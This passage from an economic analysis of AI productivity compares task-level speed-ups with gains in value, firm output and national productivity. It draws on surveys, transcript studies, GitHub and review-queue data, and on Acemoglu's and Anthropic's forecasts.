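The same example shows why the ordering holds. With AI, the engineer could have kept the old mix and produced a third more of everything. They chose a different mix, so the new mix must be worth at least as much as that, and the uplift in value must be at least 33 percent. Before AI, the new mix would have taken 12 hours, so in an eight-hour day the engineer could have produced two-thirds as much of everything in it. They chose four of each instead, so four of each must be worth at least two-thirds of what they produce now. The uplift in value therefore can't exceed 50 percent.

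Economists have used this argument since the 1920s to measure the cost of living. Here, time corresponds to money, and the time a task takes corresponds to its price. An index based on what people used to buy understates the benefit of a price cut, because it ignores that they switch to whatever became cheaper. An index based on what they buy now overstates the benefit, because they would not have bought all those things at the old prices.

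Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, gives the example of an invention that cuts the price of gold by 99 percent. People who bought no gold before seem to gain nothing if the gain is measured by their old purchases. If they then spend 1 percent of their income on gold objects, their new purchases would have cost about twice their income at the old price, so the invention seems to have doubled their income if the gain is measured by those new purchases.

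The gap between the two bounds widens as AI's effect on a task grows. In METR's second example, AI cuts the time for a pull request from five hours to one, while a document takes one hour with or without AI. With the same formula for value, the engineer goes from four documents and 0.8 pull requests a day to four of each.

| | Pull requests twice as fast | Pull requests five times as fast |
|---|---|---|
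| Uplift on old tasks | 33% | 67% |
| Uplift in value | 41% | 124% |
| Uplift on new tasks | 50% | 200% |

All three measures are equal when people do the same mix of tasks with AI as without it. This is roughly true of the customer-support agents, whose customers bring the same problems either way. It was probably also true of METR's first trial, since AI didn't seem to change what the developers worked on.

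The ordering holds only if people divide their time to produce the most value and know how much AI speeds up each task. The version with ratios also requires that doing twice as much of everything is worth twice as much. METR lists several ways real workers depart from these assumptions. For example, they act on the speed-up they perceive, and they may spend time on a tool now because they expect to get better at it.

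The first developer trial shows that the assumption about knowledge can fail. Suppose AI makes pull requests take 20 percent longer, but the engineer in the first example believes it speeds them up and so moves an hour a day from documents to pull requests. Uplift on old tasks is then −9 percent (8/8.8) and uplift on new tasks is −10 percent. The value produced falls by 12 percent, which is below both bounds.

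### The share of time that AI affects

The choice between old and new tasks also matters when people multiply a speed-up by the share of working time it applies to. Suppose AI makes someone five times as fast at work that takes 10 percent of their time. How much more they produce depends on whether that 10 percent was measured before or after they began using AI. It also depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily more of one kind of work makes up for less of another.

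If s is the share of time before AI, β the speed-up and ε the elasticity, output is multiplied by

((1 − s) + s β^(ε − 1))^(1/(ε − 1))

The formula is undefined at ε = 1, but it approaches β^s as ε approaches 1. Cunningham calculated the gain for both ways of measuring the share.

| Elasticity of substitution | Gain if the share was 10% before AI | Gain if the share is 10% after AI |
|---|---|---|
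| 0 | 8.7% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 26% |
| 1 | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| 2 | 40% | 8.7% |

An elasticity of zero means that the person needs the two kinds of work in fixed proportions, such as one test for every feature. When AI speeds up the tests, they take up less of the day, so a share of 10 percent after AI implies a share of about 36 percent before it, and a large gain. With an elasticity of 2, the person shifts towards the work that AI speeds up. The same 10 percent then implies a share of only about 2 percent before AI, so AI has sped up work that the person used to spend little time on.

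Knowing only that workers now spend a tenth of their time on tasks that AI makes five times as fast isn't enough to distinguish a gain of 9 percent from one of 40 percent. Asking the workers how they spent their time before AI would narrow the range considerably. Cunningham guesses that AI mostly speeds up work that people wouldn't otherwise have done, which would put the gain near the bottom of the last column.

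### Cadillac tasks

METR uses "Cadillac task" for a task that people do only because AI has made it quick, and that adds much less value than the time saved would suggest. In Cunningham's comparison, AI has made a Cadillac as cheap as a Toyota instead of making all cars cheaper. A Toyota buyer who now gets a Cadillac for the same money is better off, but by less than the difference between the old prices, because they would already have bought the Cadillac if it had been worth that much more to them.

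One of the two economists behind *Formal Uplift* started building apps for personal use once an AI model could produce a working one from a single request. He had done almost no such programming before, when each app would have taken months. Cunningham and Whitfill take this as evidence that the apps were worth little compared with that effort.

The effect on measured productivity can be large. Suppose a researcher spends four hours of a 40-hour week using AI to make a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand, and does everything else unaided. The week's work would have taken 36 + 120 = 156 hours without AI, so uplift on new tasks is 3.9 times. If the website is worth as much as six hours of the researcher's ordinary work, the value of the week rises by 5 percent, from 40 hours' worth to 42.

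People who judge AI by how long their current work would have taken without it are estimating the speedup on the tasks they do now that they have AI, so they can feel several times as productive while producing only slightly more value. Cunningham and Whitfill suggest that this partly explains why workers report being two to ten times as productive while national productivity grows only modestly. They don't measure how much it explains, and workers may simply be overestimating the time they save, as the developers in METR's study did.

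A task that nobody did before AI can also be very valuable. The researcher's choices show only that the website is worth more than the four hours it takes now and less than the 120 it would have taken before. If it were worth 100 hours of ordinary work, the value of the researcher's week would have more than tripled. To estimate where a task falls in that range, we need evidence of what the result is worth, such as whether anyone uses the website.

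### What workers report

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders, to try to separate speed from value. It asked them how long their current tasks would take without AI, and the median answer was three times as long. It also asked three questions about value, such as how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would need to replace them. The median answers to these ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

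The difference between speed and value is in the direction the theory predicts, though METR had expected it to be larger. This agreement doesn't show that either number is right. Two of the value questions should have produced nearly the same answer but didn't. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed took part, and those with strong views on AI may have been more likely to reply.

METR also examined seven people who had estimated their gain in value at ten times or more on at least two questions. It could inspect public work by two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain. METR's own employees, who knew about the developer trial, gave lower estimates than any other group. They may have corrected for a common bias, or overcorrected for it.

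The developer trial is the only study METR knows of that compared workers' estimates of their own speed-up with measurements of the same workers. The two differed by about 40 percentage points. Nobody knows whether the error is still that large, so subtracting 40 points from every survey answer would be a mistake.

Other surveys suggest that answers can change for reasons unrelated to the tools. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) reports that in an annual survey by the software company Atlassian, the share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week dropped from 68 to 26 percent in a year. AI coding tools improved greatly over that time, so the real savings probably didn't shrink that much. Developers may have become more realistic, or the second survey may have reached different people. In METR's survey, by contrast, the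 median respondent thought AI's contribution to the value of their work had grown from 1.3 times in March 2025 to 2 times a year later.

### What transcripts of AI use show

Records of people working with AI avoid some of the problems of relying on memory. A METR researcher collected 5,305 transcripts from seven METR technical staff who used the coding agent Claude Code in January 2026. An AI model read a summary of each transcript and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful parts. Dividing these estimates by the time each person spent gave time-savings factors ranging from 1.5 to 13 across the seven staff.

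METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound on the productivity gain. The figures leave out meetings and other work done without Claude Code. Someone who works four times as fast for half of an eight-hour day and at normal speed for the rest does 20 hours' worth of work, or 2.5 times as much as usual. The model's time estimates also tended to be higher than people's, though typically within a factor of two or three, on the 34 tasks where the two could be compared.

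Cadillac tasks, which a person wouldn't have done without AI, lower the gain further. METR checked eight pull requests by one employee and found that such tasks made up about 47 percent of the estimated time all the work would have taken without AI. If that employee worked four times as fast with AI, and the extra work were worth nothing, the gain on AI-assisted work would be only 2.1 times. Eight pull requests by one person are too few to justify applying this correction to everyone, but they show that the extra work can be a large part of the total.

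Epoch AI applied a similar method to 41 regular contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, whose code is public. On 8 percent of the days a contributor was active in the second quarter of 2026, their changes would have taken an unaided engineer more than 24 hours, up from about 1 percent in the second half of 2025. No one could do this much by hand in a day, so without AI those engineers would have built less or something simpler. Epoch AI therefore also considers its estimates an upper bound on the time saved.

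Transcripts can also show gains that a trial misses. The METR employee with the largest savings averaged more than two main agents running at once, while most of the others rarely had more than one. Trials that time each task separately give people little chance to work this way. Running several agents may have caused the larger savings, or that employee may have had more work suited to parallel agents, and some of the extra output may have had little value.

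## From faster workers to more productive firms

Most products need work from several people before anyone can use them. An engineer who runs several agents at once may write far more code, but the firm can't sell a feature until someone has reviewed, tested and released it. To predict the firm's productivity gain from the engineer's, one needs to know how much of the whole process AI speeds up and what happens at the other steps.

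### Amdahl's law

The simplest estimate comes from an argument about parallel computing that the computer architect Gene Amdahl made in 1967. If AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged,

overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − p + p/s)

Suppose a software feature takes 100 hours, of which 30 are coding, and AI makes coding five times as fast. Coding now takes 6 hours and everything else still takes 70, so the feature takes 76 hours. The firm can build 32 percent more features in the same number of hours (100/76 = 1.32). If coding took no time, the gain would be only 43 percent (100/70 = 1.43).

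The 30 hours are realistic. According to *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), writing and testing code makes up roughly 25 to 35 percent of software development. The rest is review, working out requirements, debugging, meetings and documentation. A tool that wrote and tested code instantly would therefore raise output by 33 to 54 percent.

Amdahl's law assumes that the other 70 hours stay the same, but code that nobody on the team wrote can take longer to review and repair. If each feature needs 10 more hours of review and rework, it takes 86 hours and the gain falls to 16 percent. If it needs 24 more hours, there is no gain. The law also assumes that the firm can use the saved coding hours at the other steps. That is easy when one person does everything, but a programmer with a free afternoon may not be able to do the security check that is delaying the release.

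### When one step limits another

Economists describe this problem with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES. Let X be the amount of code and H the amount of human work at all the other steps, both measured relative to their levels before AI. If θ is the share of the work that was coding, output relative to its old level is

Y = (θX^ρ + (1 − θ)H^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

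Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between code and the other work. When σ is below 1, the two are complements, so extra code is of limited use without more review and testing. When σ is above 1, they are substitutes. When σ equals 1, the formula becomes X^θ H^(1−θ).

The table shows what happens to the example firm, with θ = 0.3, when each hour of coding yields five times as much. In the middle column, everyone stays at their old step. In the last column, the firm moves people to where they add most to output, as in the previous section's formula for a single worker's time.

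| Elasticity of substitution | Gain if nobody moves | Gain if people move freely |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 0% | 32% |
| 0.25 (complements) | 12.5% | 37% |
| 1 (unit case) | 62% | 62% |
| 2 (substitutes) | 88% | 120% |

The 32 percent from Amdahl's law assumes that tasks are needed in fixed proportions and that people can move freely between them. If the same firm keeps its programmers and reviewers in their current roles, it gets more unreviewed code but no extra features. When the elasticity of substitution is one, reassigning people makes no difference, because the best division of time stays the same.

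When coding and other work are complements (σ below 1) and workers don't move between tasks, better coding tools soon add little to output. As the amount of code grows without limit, output approaches (1 − θ)^(σ/(σ − 1)) times its old level. At an elasticity of 0.25, even unlimited code raises the gain only from 12.5 percent to 12.6 percent. With an elasticity of 1 or more, the gain has no limit. A forecast that combines a large task-level speed-up with a guess about σ therefore depends heavily on that guess.

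### One weak step can spoil the product

Extra output is also worth less if its quality falls. EIG's *The Last Ten Per Cent*, an essay from an American think tank, discusses the economist Michael Kremer's O-ring model, in which a weak link reduces the value of the whole effort. The name refers to the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In the model, the qualities of the steps multiply, so output is proportional to

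q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

where each q is the quality of one step, such as the chance of getting it right. If AI-written code lowers the chance that a feature works from 95 to 85 percent, the firm in the example makes 32 percent more features but only 18 percent more working ones (1.32 × 0.85/0.95). That is before anyone repairs the broken ones or apologises to customers.

The O-ring model can also make AI more useful than a task-level test would suggest. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) consider a worker who has a fixed amount of time and uses any time a machine frees up to do the remaining tasks better. Suppose a consultant splits the day between an analysis and a presentation and does each at a quality of 0.7, so the combined quality is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. If a machine makes the presentation at a quality of 0.6, the consultant can spend the whole day on the analysis and raise its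 quality to 0.9, which brings the combined quality to 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. The firm should therefore use the machine, even though a capability evaluation would correctly show that it makes worse presentations than the consultant.

### How much of the extra code reaches users

Software development is a good test of these models because developers leave a record at every stage. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar one who was active in the same week a year earlier, and compared how the two groups' output changed. The table gives the effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a saved bundle of changes, and a release is a version packaged for users.

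| Outcome | Autocomplete | Agents that a developer supervises |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

When the economists included agents that work unsupervised, the combined effect of all three generations of tools was 180 percent more commits but only 30 percent more releases. These totals combine effects from different groups of developers, so they may be too high for a developer who adopts one tool after another. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) found large, early gains in speed only in open-source projects where an agent was the first AI tool used. Projects that already used AI-assisted code editors gained little, or only briefly.

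To explain the pattern for autocomplete, Demirer and colleagues fitted a chain of CES functions in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort. The best fit had an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 and a weight of 0.75 on the previous stage's output. With those values, even unlimited code would raise output at the next stage by at most 59 percent. Agents exceeded that limit, with 187 percent more files changed. The economists attribute this to agents also helping at later stages. If they are right, the model's limits depend on which steps the tools can do, and better tools may remove some of those limits.

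The developers weren't randomly assigned to use coding agents, and people often adopt a tool just as they start a busy period, which could inflate the measured effect. To check for this bias, the economists ran the same analysis for Docker, a popular non-AI tool for packaging software. Docker adopters' commits settled at 23 percent above the comparison group's, far less than the effect of coding agents on commits but slightly more than their effect on releases. Docker may itself make developers more productive, so 23 percent is an upper limit on the bias in commits.

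Another problem with counting releases is that they have no fixed size. A developer who puts twice as many features into the same number of releases would show no gain. The drop from lines of code to releases therefore reflects both a real bottleneck and a change of unit, and so does the elasticity of 0.25.

The study's evidence from app stores is closer to what users receive. The number of new iPhone apps per month rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 before coding agents to about 100,000 in April 2026. But total use of each month's new apps in their first three months stayed roughly flat on Apple's and Google's stores, and kept falling for Chrome browser extensions. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79 to 86 percent.

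Perhaps the extra apps are poor, or perhaps people have no more time than before to find and try new ones. The data don't show which explanation is right. They also leave out improvements to existing apps and the software that firms write for themselves, where a typical employer would look for gains.

### Review queues inside one company

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a single company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for AI tools without limit, so it was a favourable case.

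By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. Developers chose when to adopt AI, so the researchers compared each one's output before and after adoption, relative to colleagues in the same months. Their main estimate was that AI multiplied output by 1.46. The rest of the increase was common to all developers, and the researchers couldn't tell from the data whether AI caused it. Starting to use AI raised output by only about 12 percent. Most of the estimated gain came with accumulated use, although more productive developers also accumulate use faster.

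The extra work then fell to reviewers. The company's pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled. Among pull requests by the same author in the same month, the AI-written ones took about 20 percent longer to go from first human review to merging.

The company avoided a much longer queue by changing how it reviewed code. The share of pull requests that got an automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 percent, while the share that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39 to 21 percent. In terms of Amdahl's law, the company sped up a second step. This is a gain if the automated reviewers catch what people would have caught, but otherwise the firm has moved the work to whoever deals with the faults later.

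Nothing suggests a sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. But He and colleagues had no data on outages or on how hard the code will be to maintain, and those are the problems one would expect from less thorough review.

The study also doesn't measure what the extra pull requests were worth. Pull requests were the company's official target, which gave everyone a reason to produce more of them. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so engineers didn't simply split their work into smaller pieces, but AI tools also tend to write longer code for the same job. Output per developer leaves out the cost of the tools. Spending on Claude Code alone rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026.

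### Figures from vendors and surveys

The most widely quoted figures on review queues come from Faros AI, a company that sells analytics to engineering departments. In its 2025 data on more than 10,000 developers, teams with high AI adoption completed 21 percent more tasks and merged 98 percent more pull requests, but review took 91 percent longer. Its *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* calls this a productivity paradox because organisation-wide delivery measures stayed flat.

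Faros AI's later data cover 22,000 developers and compare each organisation's periods of lowest and highest AI use. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) reports that the median time in review was 441.5 percent longer when AI use was highest, and that 31.3 percent more pull requests were merged without review. Much else may have changed between those periods, and Faros AI profits when managers worry about what they aren't measuring. Academic researchers found changes in the same direction at the company with the doubling target, but the size of the increases is much less certain than their direction.

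DORA, a research group at Google, surveys software professionals about how well their teams deliver. It measures throughput (how often and how quickly changes reach users) separately from instability (how often changes fail or force unplanned rework). In 2024, teams that used more AI did worse on both. In 2025, teams that used more AI had higher throughput but still had more instability, as the analyst firm RedMonk (2025) noted. The 2025 results are from DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), which drew on nearly 5,000 responses from June and July of that year.

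DORA writes that AI "improves" throughput and "increases" instability, but a survey can't establish that AI caused either change. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) points out that the data are observational, so AI may not be the cause of the instability. Teams under pressure to ship quickly might both use more AI and break more things. The effects are also modest, since DORA's chart of them runs only to about 0.2 on a standardised scale. Google, which runs DORA, sells AI coding tools, though it did publish the unfavourable 2024 result.

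More than 80 percent of DORA's respondents believed AI had made them more productive. They could be right even if their teams delivered no more reliably than before, because they were answering a question about their own step in the process.

### What happens to whole firms

Studies of whole firms avoid the problem of counting code because they measure sales and staff. For *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), economists working with central banks surveyed senior managers at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. They asked how AI had affected sales per employee over the previous three years.

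About 69 percent of the firms used AI, but 89 percent of executives reported no effect on productivity. The average reported gain was 0.29 percent over three years. Executives expected another 1.4 percent over the next three years, and U.S. executives expected 2.3 percent. The panels are good, since their reports of sales and employment closely track national figures.

It is less clear that executives can detect AI's effect. Sales per employee change by several percent a year for many reasons, and executives would not notice a gain of half a percent without careful measurement. They also answered in five broad bands. The economists counted "no impact" as zero, a gain of up to 5 percent as 2.5 percent, and anything larger as 7.5 percent. If the 89 percent who reported no impact had in fact gained half a percent each, the average would be about 0.7 percent, more than double the published figure.

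The effect on firms may also be small because employees use AI for only a small part of the week. In a companion survey, American employees reported using AI for an average of about 1.8 hours a week. If AI doubles the speed of the work done in those hours, the output of a 40-hour week rises by at most 4.5 percent. Such light use rules out large gains for the average firm, even if every trial of the tools is accurate and workers put every saved minute to good use.

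*AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) estimated a larger effect, using company accounts and surveys of about 12,000 European firms from 2019 to 2024. Firms that adopt AI were often more productive to begin with, so comparing them directly with other firms would be misleading. The study therefore matched each European firm with five similar American firms and used their AI adoption in place of its own. Adoption measured this way was associated with 4 percent higher revenue per employee and no fewer employees. The gains were largest among medium and large firms.

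The 4 percent estimate is sensitive to the method. It was 16 percent before the economists controlled for each firm's investment, profitability, debt and total assets. Even with these controls, the standard error implies a range of roughly 0.4 to 8 percent. Turnover can also rise because a firm takes customers from its competitors, in which case the industry as a whole doesn't gain.

A more basic problem is that the matching pairs firms partly by whether they innovate and whether they formally monitor their performance. A well-managed European firm is therefore more likely to be matched with American firms that use AI, whether or not it uses AI itself. Good management raises productivity on its own, and the controls don't include it directly, so some of the 4 percent may come from management rather than AI.

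The two firm-level studies also measure different technologies. The European survey counted big data analytics and other older kinds of machine learning as AI, and most of its data come from before firms used chatbots widely. Its 4 percent estimate therefore can't be used to dispute the executives' 0.29 percent or to support the results of the ChatGPT trials. Neither study assigned AI to firms at random, and both ended before the coding agents of 2026.

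### Reorganising work around the tool

Amdahl's law assumes a fixed process, so a firm that changes its process can gain more than the law predicts. In the earlier example, some of the 70 hours of other work exist only because coding used to be slow. People write long specifications and hold meetings to approve them so that nobody spends a week building the wrong thing. When a working prototype takes an hour, the team can build one and show it to the customer instead. If that removes 30 of the 70 hours, the feature takes 46 hours instead of 76, and output per hour rises by 117 percent instead of 32 percent.

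*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and Immorlica, 2026) gives a theory of how such gains could arise. It models work as a sequence of steps, some of which AI can do. If those steps are next to each other, AI can do them as a chain with one check at the end, but if they are scattered, a person has to hand over the work and check the result each time. It can even make sense to give AI a step that people do better, if having a person do it would break the chain.

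Two firms with the same tasks can therefore get different gains from the same tool if they do those tasks in a different order. Improving the tool may also bring little benefit until it can do the step that joins two chains. The economists found that, as their model predicts, AI is more likely to carry out a step when it also carries out the neighbouring ones. This finding supports the idea of chains but doesn't measure how much firms gain by rearranging them.

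Factory electrification is the usual historical example, thanks largely to the economic historian Paul David. Many early adopters used one large electric motor to turn the same overhead shafts and belts that a steam engine had turned. This saved some fuel, but power was only a few percent of a typical factory's costs. Later factories gave each machine its own motor, so machines no longer had to be lined up under a shaft. Firms could then build lighter, single-storey plants and arrange the machines to follow the order of the work. In the United States, the large productivity gains came mainly in the 1920s, about forty years after the first power stations opened.

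Someone who compared a steam engine with an electric motor in 1900 would have measured the fuel saved and missed most of the eventual gain. A firm can therefore gain more from a technology than the task-level saving, but this example doesn't show that AI will follow the same path. Historians study electricity because it succeeded, and they write less about technologies that firms reorganised around for little return. A factory owner could also measure the benefit of a new layout by counting finished goods, whereas a software firm that removes its specifications and human reviewers may not know for years whether it needed them.

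Computers followed a similar pattern between the 1970s and the 1990s. As He and colleagues recount, heavy spending on information technology raised productivity only in firms that also reorganised their work, taught new skills and let more people make decisions.

Early signs point to the same pattern with AI. In the European study, adopters gained more when they also invested in software and data or in training. The foreword to DORA's report describes a pilot at Adidas in which teams that could change their software independently gained 20 to 30 percent, while teams tied to the company's central planning system gained little or nothing. This is the company's own account, and its measures include commits and pull requests.

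The company with the doubling target offers a closer parallel to the old and new factories. Adopting AI raised developers' output by 44 percent in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12 percent in older ones, and the smaller effect could be due to chance. The newer repositories also use more modern programming languages and tools, so age may not explain the difference. If it does, a firm can't get the larger gain just by giving everyone a licence, and no trial of the tool has included the expense of rebuilding older systems.

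## From task savings to national productivity

Surveys and company accounts describe what AI has done for firms so far. To forecast its effect on a whole country, economists usually scale up the results of task-level studies with a formula. Many use the same formula, yet two of the best-known forecasts for the next ten years differ by a factor of about 16.

### Hulten's theorem

The economist Charles Hulten published the formula in 1978. Suppose that electricity sales equal 4 percent of a country's GDP, and that the producers become 1 percent more productive. They can then make the same amount of electricity with 1 percent less labour, fuel and equipment. The saved inputs cost 0.04 percent of GDP, and other firms can use them to make goods worth about that much. The producers could instead keep the inputs and make 1 percent more electricity, which buyers would also value at about 0.04 percent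 of GDP. Either way, the economy gains the sector's sales as a share of GDP, multiplied by its productivity improvement.

Adding this up over all producers gives Hulten's theorem:

d log TFP = Σ λᵢ × d log Aᵢ

Here Aᵢ is the productivity of producer i, and λᵢ is its sales divided by GDP. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output relative to all inputs combined. Because firms sell to each other as well as to consumers, the sales shares add up to more than one, and a productivity gain in electricity also reaches everything made with it. To apply the theorem to AI, economists treat tasks as the producers. The national gain is then the affected tasks' share of costs multiplied by the average saving on those tasks.

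The theorem requires an efficient economy, in which prices reflect what things are worth. If a monopolist holds back output to keep its price high, buyers value an extra unit at more than it costs to make, and the theorem can understate the gain. It can also overstate the gain, as when two companies' lawyers use the time AI saves them to send each other longer filings that may add nothing of value.

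The theorem is exact only for very small changes, because it uses spending shares from before the change. Anyone who applies it to a large change has to assume that the shares stay the same, which happens when the elasticity of substitution is one. With that elasticity, people spend the same share of their time on a task that becomes five times as fast, and do five times as much of it.

### When the change is large

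*The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019) shows how inaccurate the theorem can be. Losing half of U.S. electricity production would do far more damage than losing half of Walmart, because factories stop without power, while shoppers can go to another store. The theorem implies that the damage would be the same, since electricity producers and Walmart each have sales of roughly 4 percent of U.S. GDP.

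To capture the difference, the two economists add a second term. If a is the change in the logarithm of a producer's productivity, then

change in log output ≈ λa + ½ (dλ/da) a²

The second term depends on how the producer's share of sales changes with its productivity. If other firms can't do without electricity, a shortage raises its price and its share of spending, so each further loss reduces national output more. When electricity becomes plentiful, its price falls so far that its share shrinks, and each further gain adds less to output. Goods that easily replace each other have the opposite pattern.

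For example, suppose that electricity has a 4 percent share and an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 with everything else, and that workers can't change jobs. The CES formula from the previous section then gives these results.

| Change in electricity output | Effect if spending shares stay fixed | Effect at an elasticity of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Falls by half | −2.7% | −7.9% |
| Doubles | +2.8% | +1.2% |

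In real data, including the second term almost tripled the estimated damage from the oil shocks of the 1970s, from 0.23 to 0.61 percent of world output. The term also matters for slow changes. As some industries became more productive, Americans spent a growing share of their income on the industries that hadn't, which economists call Baumol's cost disease. Baqaee and Farhi calculate that this reduced total U.S. TFP growth between 1948 and 2014 by 20 percentage points.

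The theorem can also overstate or understate the effect of a large productivity gain on GDP depending on the level of analysis. Products from different industries tend to be complements, while products from firms in the same industry tend to be substitutes. A large gain at one software company can therefore add more to GDP than the theorem predicts, because the company takes over work from its rivals. The same gain across a whole industry adds less than the theorem predicts.

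### Acemoglu's estimate

The low forecast is by the economist Daron Acemoglu. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, multiplies three numbers.

1. About 20 percent of work, weighted by its value, consists of tasks that AI could affect. This comes from a 2023 estimate by Eloundou and colleagues of what language models could help with.
2. Firms will find it profitable to use AI for 23 percent of those tasks within ten years.
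3. On these tasks, AI lowers costs by 14.4 percent. Acemoglu averages the 40 percent saving from Noy and Zhang's writing experiment with a gain of 14 percent for customer-support agents, which gives 27 percent. Labour makes up a little over half of the cost of the tasks, so the saving on total cost is about half as large.

The product, 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144, is a TFP gain of about 0.66 percent over ten years, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year.

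Acemoglu considers even this estimate too high, because the early trials used tasks that are easy for AI to learn, with a clear link between action and result and an objective measure of success. Much of AI's future use will involve tasks where the right decision depends on context and nobody can say for certain which answers were good. Allowing for this lowers the estimate to less than 0.53 percent. The estimate would fall by that much if about a quarter of the tasks were hard to learn and AI saved only a quarter as much on them as on the easy ones.

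The 23 percent is the weakest of the three numbers. It comes from research on computer vision, where a firm often has to pay for a system built for one job, such as checking loaves in a bakery. A chatbot subscription costs little and covers thousands of tasks. Without the 23 percent, the estimate would be about 2.9 percent instead of 0.66 percent. The figure for cost savings is also out of date, since both trials used early chatbots or their predecessors, and the calculation holds that figure constant for a decade.

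### Anthropic's estimate

The high forecast is based on conversations instead of trials. In November 2025, Anthropic sampled 100,000 conversations with Claude and had Claude estimate how long each task would take a professional without AI and how long it took with AI. By Claude's estimates, the tasks would have taken about 1.4 hours on average without AI, and AI cut the time by about 80 percent.

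The analysts then matched each conversation to a task in O*NET, a U.S. government database that lists the tasks in each occupation. They weighted every task by its share of the occupation's working time, which Claude also estimated, and by the occupation's share of all wages. They counted tasks that didn't appear in the sample as unchanged. Hulten's theorem implied that U.S. labour productivity would grow by an extra 1.8 percentage points a year for ten years, roughly doubling its recent growth rate. Software developers accounted for 19 percent of the gain.

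METR reproduces the result with a one-line calculation. The tasks in Anthropic's sample make up about 11 percent of work by wages, and an 80 percent time saving makes them five times as fast, so the productivity gain is 0.11 × ln(5), or about 17 percent over the decade.

Anthropic presents the figure as an exercise, not a prediction. The exercise assumes that the whole economy adopts AI within ten years and that the models never improve. Both estimates describe a one-time rise in the level of productivity, so if adoption took 20 years instead of ten, Anthropic's 1.8 points a year would become 0.9.

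### Why the two estimates differ

Part of the apparent gap arises because the two forecasts measure different things. Acemoglu's 0.66 percent is TFP, while Anthropic's 1.8 points are labour productivity, which is output per hour of work. When TFP rises, firms find it profitable to buy more machines and buildings, which raises output per hour further. In the standard growth model, the eventual gain in labour productivity is the TFP gain divided by labour's share of income. With a share of about 0.6, Anthropic's figure corresponds to 1.08 points of TFP a year. The gap in TFP is therefore about 16 to one, compared with 27 to one for the headline numbers.

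The rest comes from the inputs.

| Input | Acemoglu | Anthropic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work that AI affects | 4.6% | 11% | 2.4 |
| Time saved on that work | 27% | 80% | 3.0 |
| Gain counted per unit of time saved | 1 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Labour's share | 0.53 | 0.60 | 1.1 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | about 11% | 16 |

The estimates also differ in how they convert time savings into productivity gains (third row). Acemoglu counts a 27 percent time saving as a gain of 0.27, which is accurate enough for small savings. Anthropic counts an 80 percent saving as ln(5), or 1.61, which is twice the 0.80 that Acemoglu's method would give. The logarithm is correct if people who can write memos five times faster write five times as many, and the extra memos are worth having. If people need memos and everything else in fixed proportions, Amdahl's law applies, and speeding up 11 percent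 of work fivefold raises output by 9.6 percent instead of 19. About half of Anthropic's estimate therefore depends on how people use the time they save, which the conversations don't show.

In *The AI Productivity Gap*, Adhikari (2026) attributes almost all of the difference to the speed-up per task, because both forecasts have AI reaching 18 to 20 percent of wages. But Acemoglu then keeps only 23 percent of that share. Anthropic's share must also be smaller than Adhikari thinks, because the tenfold speed-up on a fifth of all work that Adhikari describes would add more than 4 percentage points a year under the same formula.

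Adhikari is right that the speed-up is the largest single source of disagreement. It could be larger in Anthropic's data because the models are newer, because people use Claude where they expect it to help, or because Claude estimates its own contribution poorly. Anthropic tested Claude's time estimates on 1,000 software tasks with known completion times. The estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the actual times, against 0.50 for the developers' own forecasts. That is reassuring about Claude's estimates of how long tasks take without AI, but its estimates of the time with AI are a bigger problem because they are based only on the conversation. If a user spends ten minutes getting a report and an hour checking it, the estimate includes only the ten minutes. Randomised trials include the checking time. Of the trials that Anthropic cites, some found savings of between 14 and 56 percent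 and others found none.

### The January 2026 revision

Anthropic revisited its estimate two months later, using a million chats and a million API records, and made two adjustments that critics had asked for. The first multiplies the gain on each task by Claude's success rate at that task. The second accounts for bottlenecks within an occupation. For example, a teacher still has to spend hours in the classroom even if AI speeds up lesson planning.

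| Assumption | Added labour productivity growth, points a year |
|---|---|
| Original method | 1.8 |
| Adjusted for task success | 1.0 to 1.2 |
| Tasks are complements (elasticity 0.5) | 0.7 to 0.9 |
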